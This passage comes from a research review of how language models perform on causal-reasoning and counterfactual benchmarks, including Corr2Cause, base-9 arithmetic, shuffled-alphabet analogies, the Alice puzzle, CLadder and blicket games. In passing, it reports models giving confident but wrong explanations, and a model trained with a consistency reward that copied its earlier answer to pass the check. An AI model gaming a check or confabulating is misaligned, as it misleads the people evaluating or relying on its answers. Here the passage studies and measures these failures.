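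The errors after renaming fit this explanation. F1 on claims that one variable "causes something else which causes" another dropped from 93.9 to 45.5, and F1 on the corresponding reverse claims dropped from 96.6 to 29.4. The other four kinds of hypothesis stayed above 70. On the indirect claims, the model mostly erred by labeling valid hypotheses invalid, as we would expect if it had learned to associate their wording with that label. It may also have memorized premises. Jin and colleagues drew the larger test questions at random from the whole pool, so many premises in the test set presumably also appear in the training set with a different hypothesis.

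Still, 55.5 and 67.9 are well above 26.4, so some of what the model learned carried over. Also, a small classifier taking shortcuts after fine-tuning is weak evidence of what a large general model can do when someone explains the method to it.

### Supplying the method

*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced PC-SubQ, a method that divides the PC algorithm into eight questions and puts them to a model one at a time, with worked examples for each. Each prompt includes the answers to earlier questions but leaves out most of the working. PC-SubQ beat the other prompts on all five Google and OpenAI models tested, including a prompt that only suggested using the PC algorithm. Google's PaLM 2 L scored 64 with PC-SubQ, up from 30 with ordinary worked examples. It was nearly perfect on questions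 with up to four variables and did worse on those with five or six.

PaLM 2 L's score stayed about the same when the researchers changed the letters in the worked examples, and fell only slightly when they reworded the examples. This resembles the test that the fine-tuned models had failed, because the examples no longer matched the questions. But the researchers left the questions in their published form, so the result does not show how the model would handle questions with different letters.

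The next improvement came with reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini and two versions of DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models the steps of the PC algorithm either in one prompt or in four, with a small program passing the result of each prompt to the next.

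| Model | F1 with one prompt | F1 with four prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 48.6 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 685 billion parameters | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |

(These scores and the later ones come from a revised test set of 1,162 questions, from which Jin and colleagues had removed duplicates. The always-yes rule scores 26.8 on it, so the comparison with 2023 is close but not exact.)

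Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar describe the one-prompt scores as the models' native performance, but that prompt helps the models by naming each step of the algorithm. The models wrote much more with four prompts than with one (for o3-mini, about 11,000 tokens, or word fragments, per question instead of 4,000), so some of the gain could come from the extra working rather than from the division into stages.

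The researchers also looked at how an ordinary model goes wrong in the first step. One statement of independence is enough to remove a link, but Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which the smaller DeepSeek-R1 is built, did better on pairs that the premise mentioned often. The links it got right had an average of 4.1 independence statements, compared with 2.9 for those it got wrong. This suggests that it responded partly to repetition. On the same questions, the reasoning model rechecked the links repeatedly and made no mistakes. The researchers chose these roughly 100 questions because Llama had failed on them, so the contrast would probably be smaller on a random sample.

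### Writing out the graph

In 2026, Sun and colleagues compared two ways of using the PC algorithm. In the first, the model received instructions for the algorithm and reasoned in free text before answering. In the second, called Structured Thinking, the model first filled in a form listing the links, the pairs without links, the colliders, the arrows and the links whose direction was undetermined. It then received the completed form and used it to answer the question. For the Qwen models, software prevented entries that did not fit the form, but nothing checked whether the graph was correct.

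| Model | F1 in free text | F1 with the graph written out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75.9 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (mean of three runs) | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.4 | 88.6 |

Writing out the graph helped most for the models that scored lowest with free text. The gains of two or three points for Gemma and GPT-5.4-mini could be chance, because they come from single runs, and the three free-text runs of Qwen3.5-27B ranged from 74.6 to 81.0.

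Renaming the variables made little difference to Qwen3.5-27B, which was not fine-tuned on Corr2Cause for this test. In a single run with free-text reasoning, it scored 73.0 on the original questions, 72.3 on the renamed ones and 75.4 on the reworded ones. With the graph written out, it scored 86.4, 82.8 and 84.2. The 0.7-point drop from renaming in the free-text run is much smaller than the variation between runs, whereas the fine-tuned RoBERTa lost 27 points on the same kind of change. Qwen3.5-27B's approach did not depend on the letters or on the exact wording of the hypothesis.

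Small choices in the software could matter more than the wording. When Sun and colleagues first tested GPT-5.4-mini with the form, they used a setting that forced the model to fill it in. On six-variable questions, the model wrote about 800 tokens of working instead of 5,000, more than half of its graphs had no arrows, and it scored 74.7, well below its free-text score. When they instead asked for the form only in the prompt, the model scored 88.6. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have concluded that writing out the graph harms this model.

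### Why writing out the graph helps

Structured Thinking differs from free text in several ways at once. The model gets a second turn, reads more about graphs, and has to choose a graph before working out what that graph implies. Sun and colleagues tested these differences separately.

To test the effect of the second turn, the researchers had Qwen3.5-27B write a causal analysis in prose, then returned the analysis and asked for an answer. It scored 67.6, compared with 73.0 for a single turn of free text. The prose analysis led it to accept a few more valid hypotheses (128 instead of 119, out of 180), but also far more invalid ones (71 instead of 27). The AI judges in the image experiments also became more willing to accept an answer when they had an explanation to read, though the comparison is loose because those judges read another model's explanation while Qwen read its own. Qwen's result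 does show that more written analysis need not mean better inference. Reasoning lowered the free-text score of Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model tested, which rose from 39.2 to 45.6 when the researchers switched reasoning off.

Graph vocabulary also made little difference. Qwen3.6-27B scored 74.5 when it received the structured instructions but answered in one turn without filling in the form, compared with 75.9 for ordinary free text.

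This control is also relevant to a flaw that Sun and colleagues acknowledge in the main comparison. Their free-text instructions told the model to treat Z as a collider whenever X and Y both link to Z but not to each other, but left out the condition that Z must not be among the variables that make X and Y independent. In item 590, this rule would turn all six candidates into colliders and give the link between A and C arrows in both directions. The structured instructions include the condition, so part of the gain could come from a correct rule. The result for Qwen3.6-27B suggests otherwise, but it is a single run on a different model. It would also be hard to score 77 or 85 by following the faulty rule literally, so the models probably corrected it from what they already knew about the algorithm.

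When the software did not enforce the required form, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 86.4 to 76.9, largely because the model produced a usable graph for only 74.5% of the questions instead of 97.2%.

A model could write out a graph and then answer from the premise or a guess instead. To test whether the model used its graph, Sun and colleagues took 192 questions and replaced the correct graph with another valid one in which the hypothesis had the opposite answer. When they gave the model only the new graph and the hypothesis, it switched to the answer that fitted the new graph in 173 cases (90.1%). When they instead reordered the correct graph's entries, the answer changed in 2 cases. When they gave the model both the replacement graph and the premise, which contradicted each other, its answer fitted the graph only 28.1% of the time. The model seems to use both when both are available.

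The form does not help with every kind of reasoning. On CLUTRR, which consists of puzzles about family relationships, two GPT-5.6 models got 18% and 22% right when they had to work from graphs they had built, compared with 71% and 55% when they worked from prose notes. Even with correct graphs, they reached only 34%. The form for Corr2Cause, by contrast, has a field for each thing the PC algorithm needs. The model fills in the fields, but someone who knew the algorithm chose them.

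### Where the remaining errors arise

Sun and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B correct graphs on 128 questions to separate errors in building a graph from errors in reading it. The model's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 96.9%. All of the improvement came from six questions for which it had not produced a usable graph. On the other 122, it gave the same answers with the correct graph as with its own. In two more runs of this test, correct graphs reduced the number of errors from 15 to 5 and from 18 to 4.

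A full run on all 1,162 questions gave similar results. The model produced 945 valid CPDAGs. Of these, 930 implied the right answer, and in 933 cases the model gave the answer that its graph implied. So it rarely misreads a valid graph, and most of the remaining errors arise while it is building one. The main problem is that it sometimes produces no graph at all. This is not necessarily a mistake in causal reasoning, since a model can also run out of space for its working.

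Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar's results seem to suggest the opposite, that o3-mini builds the graph almost perfectly and then fails to read it, but the scores at their four stages measure different things. The F1 scores were 100 for links, 99 for colliders, 95 for forced arrows and 84 for the final answer. A graph with one wrong arrow still gets most of the credit at the third stage, while that arrow can reverse the answer at the fourth. Errors at each stage also carry over to later ones. The experiment with correct graphs avoids both problems, so it is better evidence of where errors arise, although it covers only one model.

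Building the graph in free text gets much harder as the number of variables grows. Sun and colleagues made 300 new questions with seven variables, half of which had the answer yes. Qwen3.5-27B scored 28.4 in free text, far below the 66.7 it would have scored by always answering yes, because it accepted only 18% of the valid hypotheses. With the graph written out, it scored 91.9. On questions with eight variables, it scored 9.3 in free text and 60.0 with the graph written out. These were single pilot runs, and the limit of 32,768 tokens may have cut some of the longer answers short. Even so, changing the format moved the model's score by more than 60 points on the seven-variable questions, which makes it hard to say that the model either has or lacks the ability to deduce causes.

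### Results without the instructions

All the high scores so far come from models that were given the algorithm. When Sun and colleagues replaced their instructions with a simple request for a causal analysis, but kept the form, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 86.4 to 36.2. A year earlier, in *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) gave Qwen3-32B essentially the same short yes-or-no prompt that GPT-4 received in 2023. The model scored 32.7 with that prompt and 48.3 when it first wrote down the stated correlations as a graph.

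Compared with GPT-4's 29.1, these scores suggest that much of the progress since 2023 is in following a procedure that someone else has supplied. The improvement is real, since PaLM 2 needed eight separate questions and a set of worked examples to reach 64, while GPT-5.4-mini reached 85.4 from one page of instructions with an error in it. But following a supplied procedure is a narrower skill than working out, from the correlations alone, how to identify causes.

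Without the instructions that Sun and colleagues removed, a model may reason well but score low because it applies a different standard of what "follows" means. Those instructions contain definitions as well as a procedure. Under the definitions, any independence missing from the premise does not hold, and a claim follows only if it is true in every graph that fits the premise. Giving a model the definitions without the procedure would settle whether this explains the low scores, and the experiment would be inexpensive.

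Both of these models are mid-sized and open-weight. Comparable scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find. The newest model that Sun and colleagues ran on Corr2Cause, GPT-5.6-terra, was given both the instructions and the form. It got about 91% of the answers right, compared with 84.5% for always answering no. The researchers counted missing answers as wrong, and of the 1,098 questions the model finished, it got about 96% right. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) claims to prove that such failures are fundamental and introduces a larger version of the benchmark, but it still uses GPT-4's score of 29.1 as the baseline for a large model without help.

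*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tests leading models with a minimal prompt, but on CounterBench rather than Corr2Cause. When told to answer in one word, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 49% and 52%, which is chance level and about the same as GPT-3.5. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no causal knowledge built in, scored 79.1%. The answers must depend heavily on surface features of the questions if such a classifier can predict most of them, so the low scores may reflect the test as much as the models. They also don't show how these models would perform on Corr2Cause.

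### What the puzzles leave out

Corr2Cause covers a small part of causal inference. Almost nine in ten of its test questions have five or six variables, and none has more. The questions assume a closed system, so there are no hidden variables. Models are also told which variables are independent, whereas a researcher has to estimate this from a limited sample and will sometimes get it wrong.

Some labels also depart from ordinary English. Jin and colleagues count X as an indirect cause of Y only if X is not also a direct cause. In item 590, A affects D both directly and through C. Most people would agree that "A causes something else which causes D", but under this definition the answer is no. A model can pick up this convention by training on the questions, but without that training it may lose points even if it reasons correctly from the words.

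Newer models may have trained on the published questions, including the reworded and renamed versions. Jin and colleagues recommended the benchmark only for models that had not seen it. Memorised answers probably don't explain Qwen3.5-27B's scores. It scored only 36.2 without the algorithm, whereas a model that had memorised the answers would not need instructions. It also scored 91.9 on seven-variable questions, which the benchmark does not contain. Sun and colleagues report neither check for GPT-5.4-mini, which had the highest score.

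## Testing models when the usual rules or facts are changed

Renaming the variables in Corr2Cause changes how a question looks but not how to solve it. A harder test changes a rule or fact that usually holds. Someone who understands addition can add in an unfamiliar number system after a short explanation, whereas someone who has only memorised sums can't. Models from 2023 and 2024 did much worse on many tests of this kind than on the usual versions. Later models do better on some of these tests, but fewer results are available for them.

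### Changing one rule at a time

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks and changed one default condition in each, but kept the general procedure the same. They call the altered versions counterfactual tasks. In causal inference, "counterfactual" refers more narrowly to what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM 2.

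One of the tasks was adding two-digit numbers. In base 10, each place is worth ten times the place to its right. In base 9 it is worth nine times as much, and the digits run from 0 to 8. To add 27 and 35 in base 9:

1. Add the right-hand digits. 7 and 5 make twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so write 3 and carry 1.
2. Add the left-hand digits and the carry. 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63.

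Converting to ordinary numbers confirms this. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, and 35 means 32. They add up to 57, which is 6 × 9 + 3, or 63 in base 9. Someone who adds out of habit would split 7 + 5 into one ten and two, write 2, and answer 62. Sums without a carry, such as 21 + 34 = 55, come out the same in both bases, so a fair test has to avoid them. Wu and colleagues' questions probably included few such sums, since Claude got 99.8% of the sums right in base 10 but only 0.2% in base 9 when it answered without working step by step.

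A model could also answer 62 because it ignored the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer depends on the changed rule. For addition, they asked which number follows a given one. In base 9, 30 follows 28, but a model still counting in base 10 will answer 29. If a model passes the check and fails the task, it responds to the changed rule but can't apply it reliably.

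GPT-4 usually passed these checks, but its scores on the tasks fell sharply. The results below are for the March 2023 version, which the researchers asked to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual score (%) | Changed score (%) | Check (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out what a Python program does | Positions in a list start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
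| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | A different rule for the number on the cards | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-4 scored barely higher when the pieces were swapped, although it could say where they were.

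The other models often failed the checks too. Claude passed 47.5% of the checks in base 9 and PaLM 2 passed 53.5%, so their near-zero scores on base-9 addition may partly reflect a failure to understand the instruction.

### Difficulty, familiarity and practice

Wu and colleagues tried to keep the changed tasks as hard as the originals, but they acknowledge that this isn't always possible. SET is an example. Normally, three cards form a set if each attribute is the same on all three or different on all three, so any two cards determine the third. Under the changed rule, exactly two of the three cards must share a number. That leaves two possible numbers for the third card, and a player has more to check. Some of GPT-4's 39-point drop may come from this extra work.

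The results for other number bases are harder to explain by difficulty. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which are common in computing, but 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. It did better in the familiar bases even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This suggests that GPT-4 relied partly on having seen similar sums.

Worked examples removed most of GPT-4's drop in accuracy in base 9. With 16 of them in the prompt, it scored 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10, so the gap shrank from about 60 points to 11.5. Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained. But the model improved without retraining, so its first score of 38.6% greatly understated what it could do when given examples. Models also did much better on Corr2Cause once researchers supplied the method.

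Wu and colleagues also found that, on most tasks, the models that did better under the usual conditions did better under the changed ones. For example, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude finished in that order on both versions of the programming task. So a model's score on a familiar task helps predict its score on an unfamiliar version, which counts against the idea that the models only recite. But the familiar score is less informative when it is close to 100%. In base 10 arithmetic, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude all got 98% to 99%, but in base 9 they got 38.6%, 9.8% and 0.9% respectively.

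The pattern reversed in spatial reasoning, where the model that did better on the familiar task did far worse on the altered one. The models had to give the coordinates of objects from descriptions that used compass directions. With the usual map, GPT-4 scored 98% and PaLM 2 scored 84%. When the researchers turned the compass 180 degrees, GPT-4 scored 9% and PaLM 2 scored 91%, although both passed every comprehension check.

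These results are for models from 2023 and shouldn't be taken to describe current ones, but a related problem appears in more recent work. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares people and language models on genuine riddles and on altered ones that look like riddles but have a plain, literal answer. The 100 human participants reasoned inventively on 63.3% of the genuine riddles and 11.6% of the altered ones. The models changed their approach significantly less. They typically erred by looking for a clever answer where the question had an obvious one, while people tended to take genuine riddles too literally. People answered only 65.8% of the questions correctly overall, but they were better than the models at noticing which kind of question they were answering.

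### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Researchers have argued for several years over whether a low score on an altered task shows a lack of reasoning or trouble with something incidental. The main example is the letter-string analogy. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat undergraduates on most such problems, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

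Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be relying on similar material in its training data. They tested GPT-3 with a shuffled alphabet and with larger steps between letters. Lewis and Mitchell ran a bigger test of the same kind in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They made 28 alphabets by reordering between 2 and 20 letters, and made others from symbols. In one alphabet, b and u trade places, so the successor problem begins with a u c d becoming a u c e.

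On the simplest problems, with all alphabets pooled, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger. The models could usually name the next or previous letter in the new alphabet, so they had mostly interpreted the change correctly. On the hardest problems all scores were low, with people at 26.0% and GPT-4 at 19.5%.

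In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had meanwhile replied to the early versions of this criticism. They pointed out that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions in a list, which language models were known to do badly. A model could therefore understand the analogy and still miscount. For example, if the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t and the last letter of a string has to move forward two places, turning k w b f into k w b t requires finding f in the list and counting past z to t.

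The researchers tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run its own code, which it typically used to look up the positions of letters. With code, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the human participants, whereas without code it did much worse than they did. According to the researchers' error counts, GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 problems with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two. It did about equally well on a second, newly invented alphabet, so it was probably not remembering published answers.

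Some of the answers counted as errors were also reasonable. In the same alphabet, for example, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Webb and colleagues found that 46% of GPT-4's errors followed an alternative rule of this type, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

However, their experiment changed how much GPT-4 could reason as well as its ability to count. The prompt without code asked for the answer alone, whereas with code GPT-4 was free to reason at length and usually did. Either the code or the extra reasoning could therefore explain the improvement. One clue suggests that counting mattered. GPT-4 solved only 1 of the 10 problems that required extending a sequence by a step of two letters, and that was the only one in which it had used code to find the size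 of the step.

Lewis and Mitchell also found a failure that counting does not explain. They gave people and models three-by-three grids of digits with one cell blank. With the blank in its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 got 81.0% right and people got 71.5%. With the blank in a random place, GPT-4 fell to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. GPT-4 could say where the blank was, and the task requires no unfamiliar alphabet or new rule. But here too the prompt asked only for a brief answer, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left step-by-step prompts and reasoning models for later work.

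In another task from the same study, solvers read a story and then choose which of two others has the same causal structure. The wrong choice has the same characters and events as the right one but connects them differently. In the original data from Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 chose correctly in 16 of 18 problems when the right story came first and in 11 of 18 when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell again found a strong effect of order for GPT-4 but not for people. The order of the choices should not affect the answers of a model that has worked out the causal structure of all three stories.

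*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that the drop persisted in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. The model's accuracy on letter strings fell as the alphabet differed more from the normal one. Llama 3.1 is not a reasoning model either, so the dispute remains open for reasoning models, which people now use for difficult problems.

### The "Alice in Wonderland" problem

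A model can also make mistakes when nothing important has changed. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle that most adults find easy. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? His sisters are Alice's M sisters and Alice herself, so the answer is M + 1. The researchers named this the "Alice in Wonderland" problem and wrote four versions that differ only in the numbers, none of which is above seven.

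GPT-4 from June 2023 averaged 48% correct, but over 60 attempts at each version of the question, it answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never. Among ordinary language models, GPT-4o had the highest average at 59%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 51%. Most of the others averaged below 40%, and several never gave a right answer.

To find out whether some smaller step caused the failures, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the puzzle's first sentence and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that had almost always failed the original puzzle did well on these, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The answer to the question about girls is also M + 1, so the models could count Alice among the girls but often failed to count her among her brother's sisters.

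The models often backed up their wrong answers with confident, plausible explanations, which Nezhurina and colleagues call confabulations. These are a small-scale example of the problem that the Qwen3.5-27B proof illustrated. But the researchers did not measure whether the explanations persuaded anyone, and the puzzle involves family relations rather than causes.

A published test can also lose its value quickly. The researchers released the puzzle in May 2024, and a month later Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out and solved nearly all of the original versions. But it did badly on an unpublished variant that mentions both Alice and her brother Bob. To see whether exposure to the puzzle could produce this pattern, the researchers trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to nearly perfect on most of the original versions, but it still failed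 the variant. Such training would therefore be enough to explain Claude's results, though the experiment doesn't prove that Claude had trained on the puzzle.

Nezhurina and colleagues therefore tested reasoning models on less exposed variants, including one about male and female friends instead of siblings. The reasoning models clearly did better than ordinary models, but most still had widely varying scores across equivalent versions. The table compares their scores on the friends problem with their scores on MATH-500, a benchmark of much harder mathematics.

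| Reasoning model | MATH-500 (%) | Friends problem (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1-32B | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
| o1-mini | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3 | 0.3 |

The score in the last row is so low that the model probably misread the problem consistently. Another 32-billion-parameter model, s1.1-32B, scored almost 70%, so model size can't be the reason.

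Two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, did better, averaging more than 70% correct over three variants with only weak swings. The paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models with strong swings, but the plotted results don't support this. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers could not rule out that these models had seen similar puzzles. The problem was smaller in the best models tested but persisted in the others. The study includes no models from 2026.

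### Changing what the model knows about causes

The base-9 addition and Alice's-sisters problems test whether a model can apply a procedure flexibly and reliably. They don't require it to work out what causes what, so a drop in performance on them is only indirect evidence about causal inference. To get more direct evidence, researchers have to change the causal facts.

In one task, Wu and colleagues took logic problems whose premises mostly agreed with common sense and rewrote the premises to contradict it. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. All four models were more often right when the premises were true in the real world, and when the correct verdict on the conclusion matched the model's belief about it. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) points out that human reasoning is also more reliable when the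 content of a problem supports the correct inference. Lower accuracy on premises that contradict common sense therefore doesn't show that a model can't reason, unless we would conclude the same about people.

CLadder, a benchmark described in the thesis *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), applies the idea to causes. Its questions fall into three groups. Commonsensical questions describe causal relations that fit what people know, anti-commonsensical questions describe relations that conflict with it, and nonsensical questions use invented words. An example made up for illustration shows why this is useful. Suppose that half of a group of patients are severely ill. 80% of the severe patients take a medicine, compared with 20% of the mild ones. They recover at these rates:

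| | With the medicine | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild illness | 90% | 80% |
| Severe illness | 40% | 30% |

Most of the people who take the medicine are severely ill, so only 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50% of them recover. Among those who don't take it, 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80 = 70% recover. The medicine looks harmful, but severity is a confounder, since it affects both who takes the medicine and who recovers. To find the effect of the medicine itself, we ask what would happen if everyone took it, and then if nobody did:

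P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z), summed over the values of z

Here Y is recovery, z is severity, and do(X) means setting X directly instead of observing it. If everyone takes the medicine, 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65% recover. If nobody does, 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55% recover, so the medicine raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points.

The calculation stays the same if we change the story around the numbers:

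| Type | Question | Answer from memory | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsensical | Does the medicine help patients recover? | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-commonsensical | Does wearing a red scarf help patients recover? | No | Yes |
| Nonsensical | Does tovic increase marn? | None | Yes |

A model that relies on memory will do well on the first type, badly on the second and no better than chance on the third, while a model that calculates should do about equally well on all three. A high score on the first type alone could therefore come from either memory or calculation. For example, in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100% on yes-or-no causal questions when the stated facts agreed with what the models had learned in training.

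CLadder also sorts its questions into three kinds, which ask about a statistical association, the effect of an intervention, or what would have happened if something had been different. The early models in the thesis, including the original GPT-3, scored close to chance. CausalCoT, a prompt that takes the model through formal steps, gave the best results on all three kinds of question, but accuracy still fell from association to intervention, and again from intervention to counterfactual questions.

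A model could score equally well on all three types of story without calculating, because other features of the questions may give the answer away. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, the October 2026 study that examined CounterBench, also analysed the program that generates CLadder's questions. It identifies three levels at which the program makes answers predictable, and a model could exploit any of them. These patterns can lie in how the program combines graphs, numbers and answers, so changing the story to red scarves or invented words may not remove them. The study therefore applies a more demanding check, deleting information that the calculation needs. A model that still answers correctly without the necessary numbers must be getting the answer some other way.

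On causal questions in this study, GPT-5.6 Sol with a medium amount of reasoning scored 88% or more in ten of eleven reported results, and 69.7% in the other. So current models can score highly when they have room to reason. But because of the shortcuts, it is unclear how much of a high score on such generated questions reflects causal inference.

### Using news that the model has not seen

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced CausalProbe-2024, which takes a different approach to separating recall from inference. Its questions come from news texts published after the tested models were released, so the models can't have memorised the texts. The benchmark has an easy and a hard version with one right answer per question, and a third version in which the number of right answers varies.

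The models did significantly worse on CausalProbe-2024 than on older causal benchmarks. The paper interprets this as support for distinguishing two levels of causal reasoning. At level 1, a model retrieves causal associations from its training data, and at level 2 it reasons about new situations as people do. On this view, the models of the time had reached only level 1.

The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A model can't have memorised the sentences in newly written text, but it may already know the kind of cause they describe. For example, a report that a drought has raised the price of olive oil may be new, yet a model can explain the rise from what it knows about earlier droughts. The new questions also differ from the old ones in ways other than date. If they are harder, scores would fall even for a model that reasoned equally well on both. A better comparison would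 test the same model on matched questions about older and newer events.

This kind of test also goes out of date. A model trained in 2026 may well have 2024 news in its training data, so its score on the original questions would no longer show whether it recalled the answers or inferred them. To find out whether the drop remains, researchers would need to rebuild the benchmark from later news.

### Making a change and then undoing it

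All of these tests require someone to write altered questions and work out the right answers. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, proposed a test in February 2026 that avoids most of this work. They call it double counterfactual consistency. The model goes through three steps:

1. It answers an ordinary question.
2. It changes something in the question and answers the new version.
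3. It reverses the change and answers again.

The third question should be equivalent to the first, so the model's score is the share of questions on which its two answers match. Suppose a shop sells 12 pens at £3 each. The model works out that they cost £36, changes the price to £5 and gets £60, then changes it back and should get £36 again. If it said £38 both times, it would still count as consistent. Lin and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it separates how well a model understands the effects of a change from how accurately it answers the original question.

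Lin and colleagues tested six fairly small open-weight models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen3 families. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most models were more accurate than consistent. On CruxEval, a set of questions about what short programs do, they were generally more consistent than accurate. Both scores were low on a set of competition mathematics problems. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised much of GSM8K, so they could answer its questions but could not handle a change. The mismatch shows that accuracy and consistency are different. But a model that reverses its own change incorrectly would also be less consistent, even if it had memorised nothing.

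The researchers also used the test to filter answers. They had a model repeat the three steps until its first and last answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. This made most of the models more accurate on GSM8K problems with an added condition that changes the answer. On problems with added irrelevant information, the Qwen models did worse when the prompt included worked examples, apparently because the examples disrupted how they usually check their work. They improved when the researchers gave instructions without examples. On altered CruxEval problems, the method helped the Llama models but made some of the others worse.

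The test has a serious weakness as a measure of causal reasoning: a model can get the third answer right after getting the second one wrong, although Lin and colleagues say that the third depends on the second. In the pen example, a model could wrongly say that 12 pens at £5 cost £50, change the price back to £3, and still pass by answering £36. It could also copy its first answer, which remains visible while it writes the third. The researchers acknowledge the danger of copying, and they found signs of it in a small Llama model that they had deliberately trained for too long with consistency as the reward. They suggest running the three steps separately so that the model can't see its first answer. Checking the second answer as well would catch errors like the one in the pen example, but it would again require questions with known answers.

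## Testing models on mechanisms they have not met before

The tests described so far give a model either the evidence or the rule. Corr2Cause lists every independence in its premise, and a base-9 problem states that the base is nine. Other researchers put a model into a small invented world, where a light comes on or an object moves according to rules the model hasn't been told. The model has to choose what to try, guess a rule from the results, and revise the guess when a result contradicts it. This is the most direct test of causal inference on unfamiliar material, because a model can't recall a rule the researchers made up. But failures are harder to interpret, since a model may choose uninformative experiments, misread the results of good ones, or lose track of what it has seen.

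### Learning what turns on a machine

In 2000 the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket task to study how children learn about causes. A machine lights up when someone puts the right objects, called blickets, on it. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and how they work. Under an "any one" rule, a single blicket is enough. Under a "both together" rule, the machine needs all the blickets at once (usually two). The causal graph has an arrow from each blicket to the machine under either rule, so the learner has to discover how the causes combine, which the graph doesn't show.

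In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the task into a text game for language models. Their paper includes the log of a game with three objects, A, B and C. B and C are the blickets, and the machine's light turns on only when both are on the machine. The player adds or removes one object at a time and sees whether the light is on.

| Move | On the machine | Light | Explanations that still fit |
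| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Add A | A | Off | Any rule under which A alone is not enough |
| 2. Add B | A, B | Off | C alone; A and C together; B and C together; all three together |
| 3. Add C | A, B, C | On | The same four |
| 4. Remove A | B, C | On | C alone; B and C together |
| 5. Remove B | C | Off | B and C together |

C needs B to turn on the light, but only the fifth move, which leaves C by itself, shows this. The light came on at the third move, when C was added, and the first four moves are all consistent with C working alone. The first five moves settled the answer, but the player made five more before stopping.

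Researchers measure how useful a move is by its information gain:

information gain = log₂(explanations before the move / explanations after it)

The fifth move cut two explanations to one, a gain of 1 bit. The third move gained nothing, and neither did the last five.

### The bias toward "any one"

GX-Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and the open-weight models Gemma 3 and QwQ. Each game had four or eight objects, two of them blickets, and a limit of 32 moves. After each game, the researchers asked about each object, and a model got credit only if it classified all of them correctly. The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and consistently did worse under the "both together" rule.

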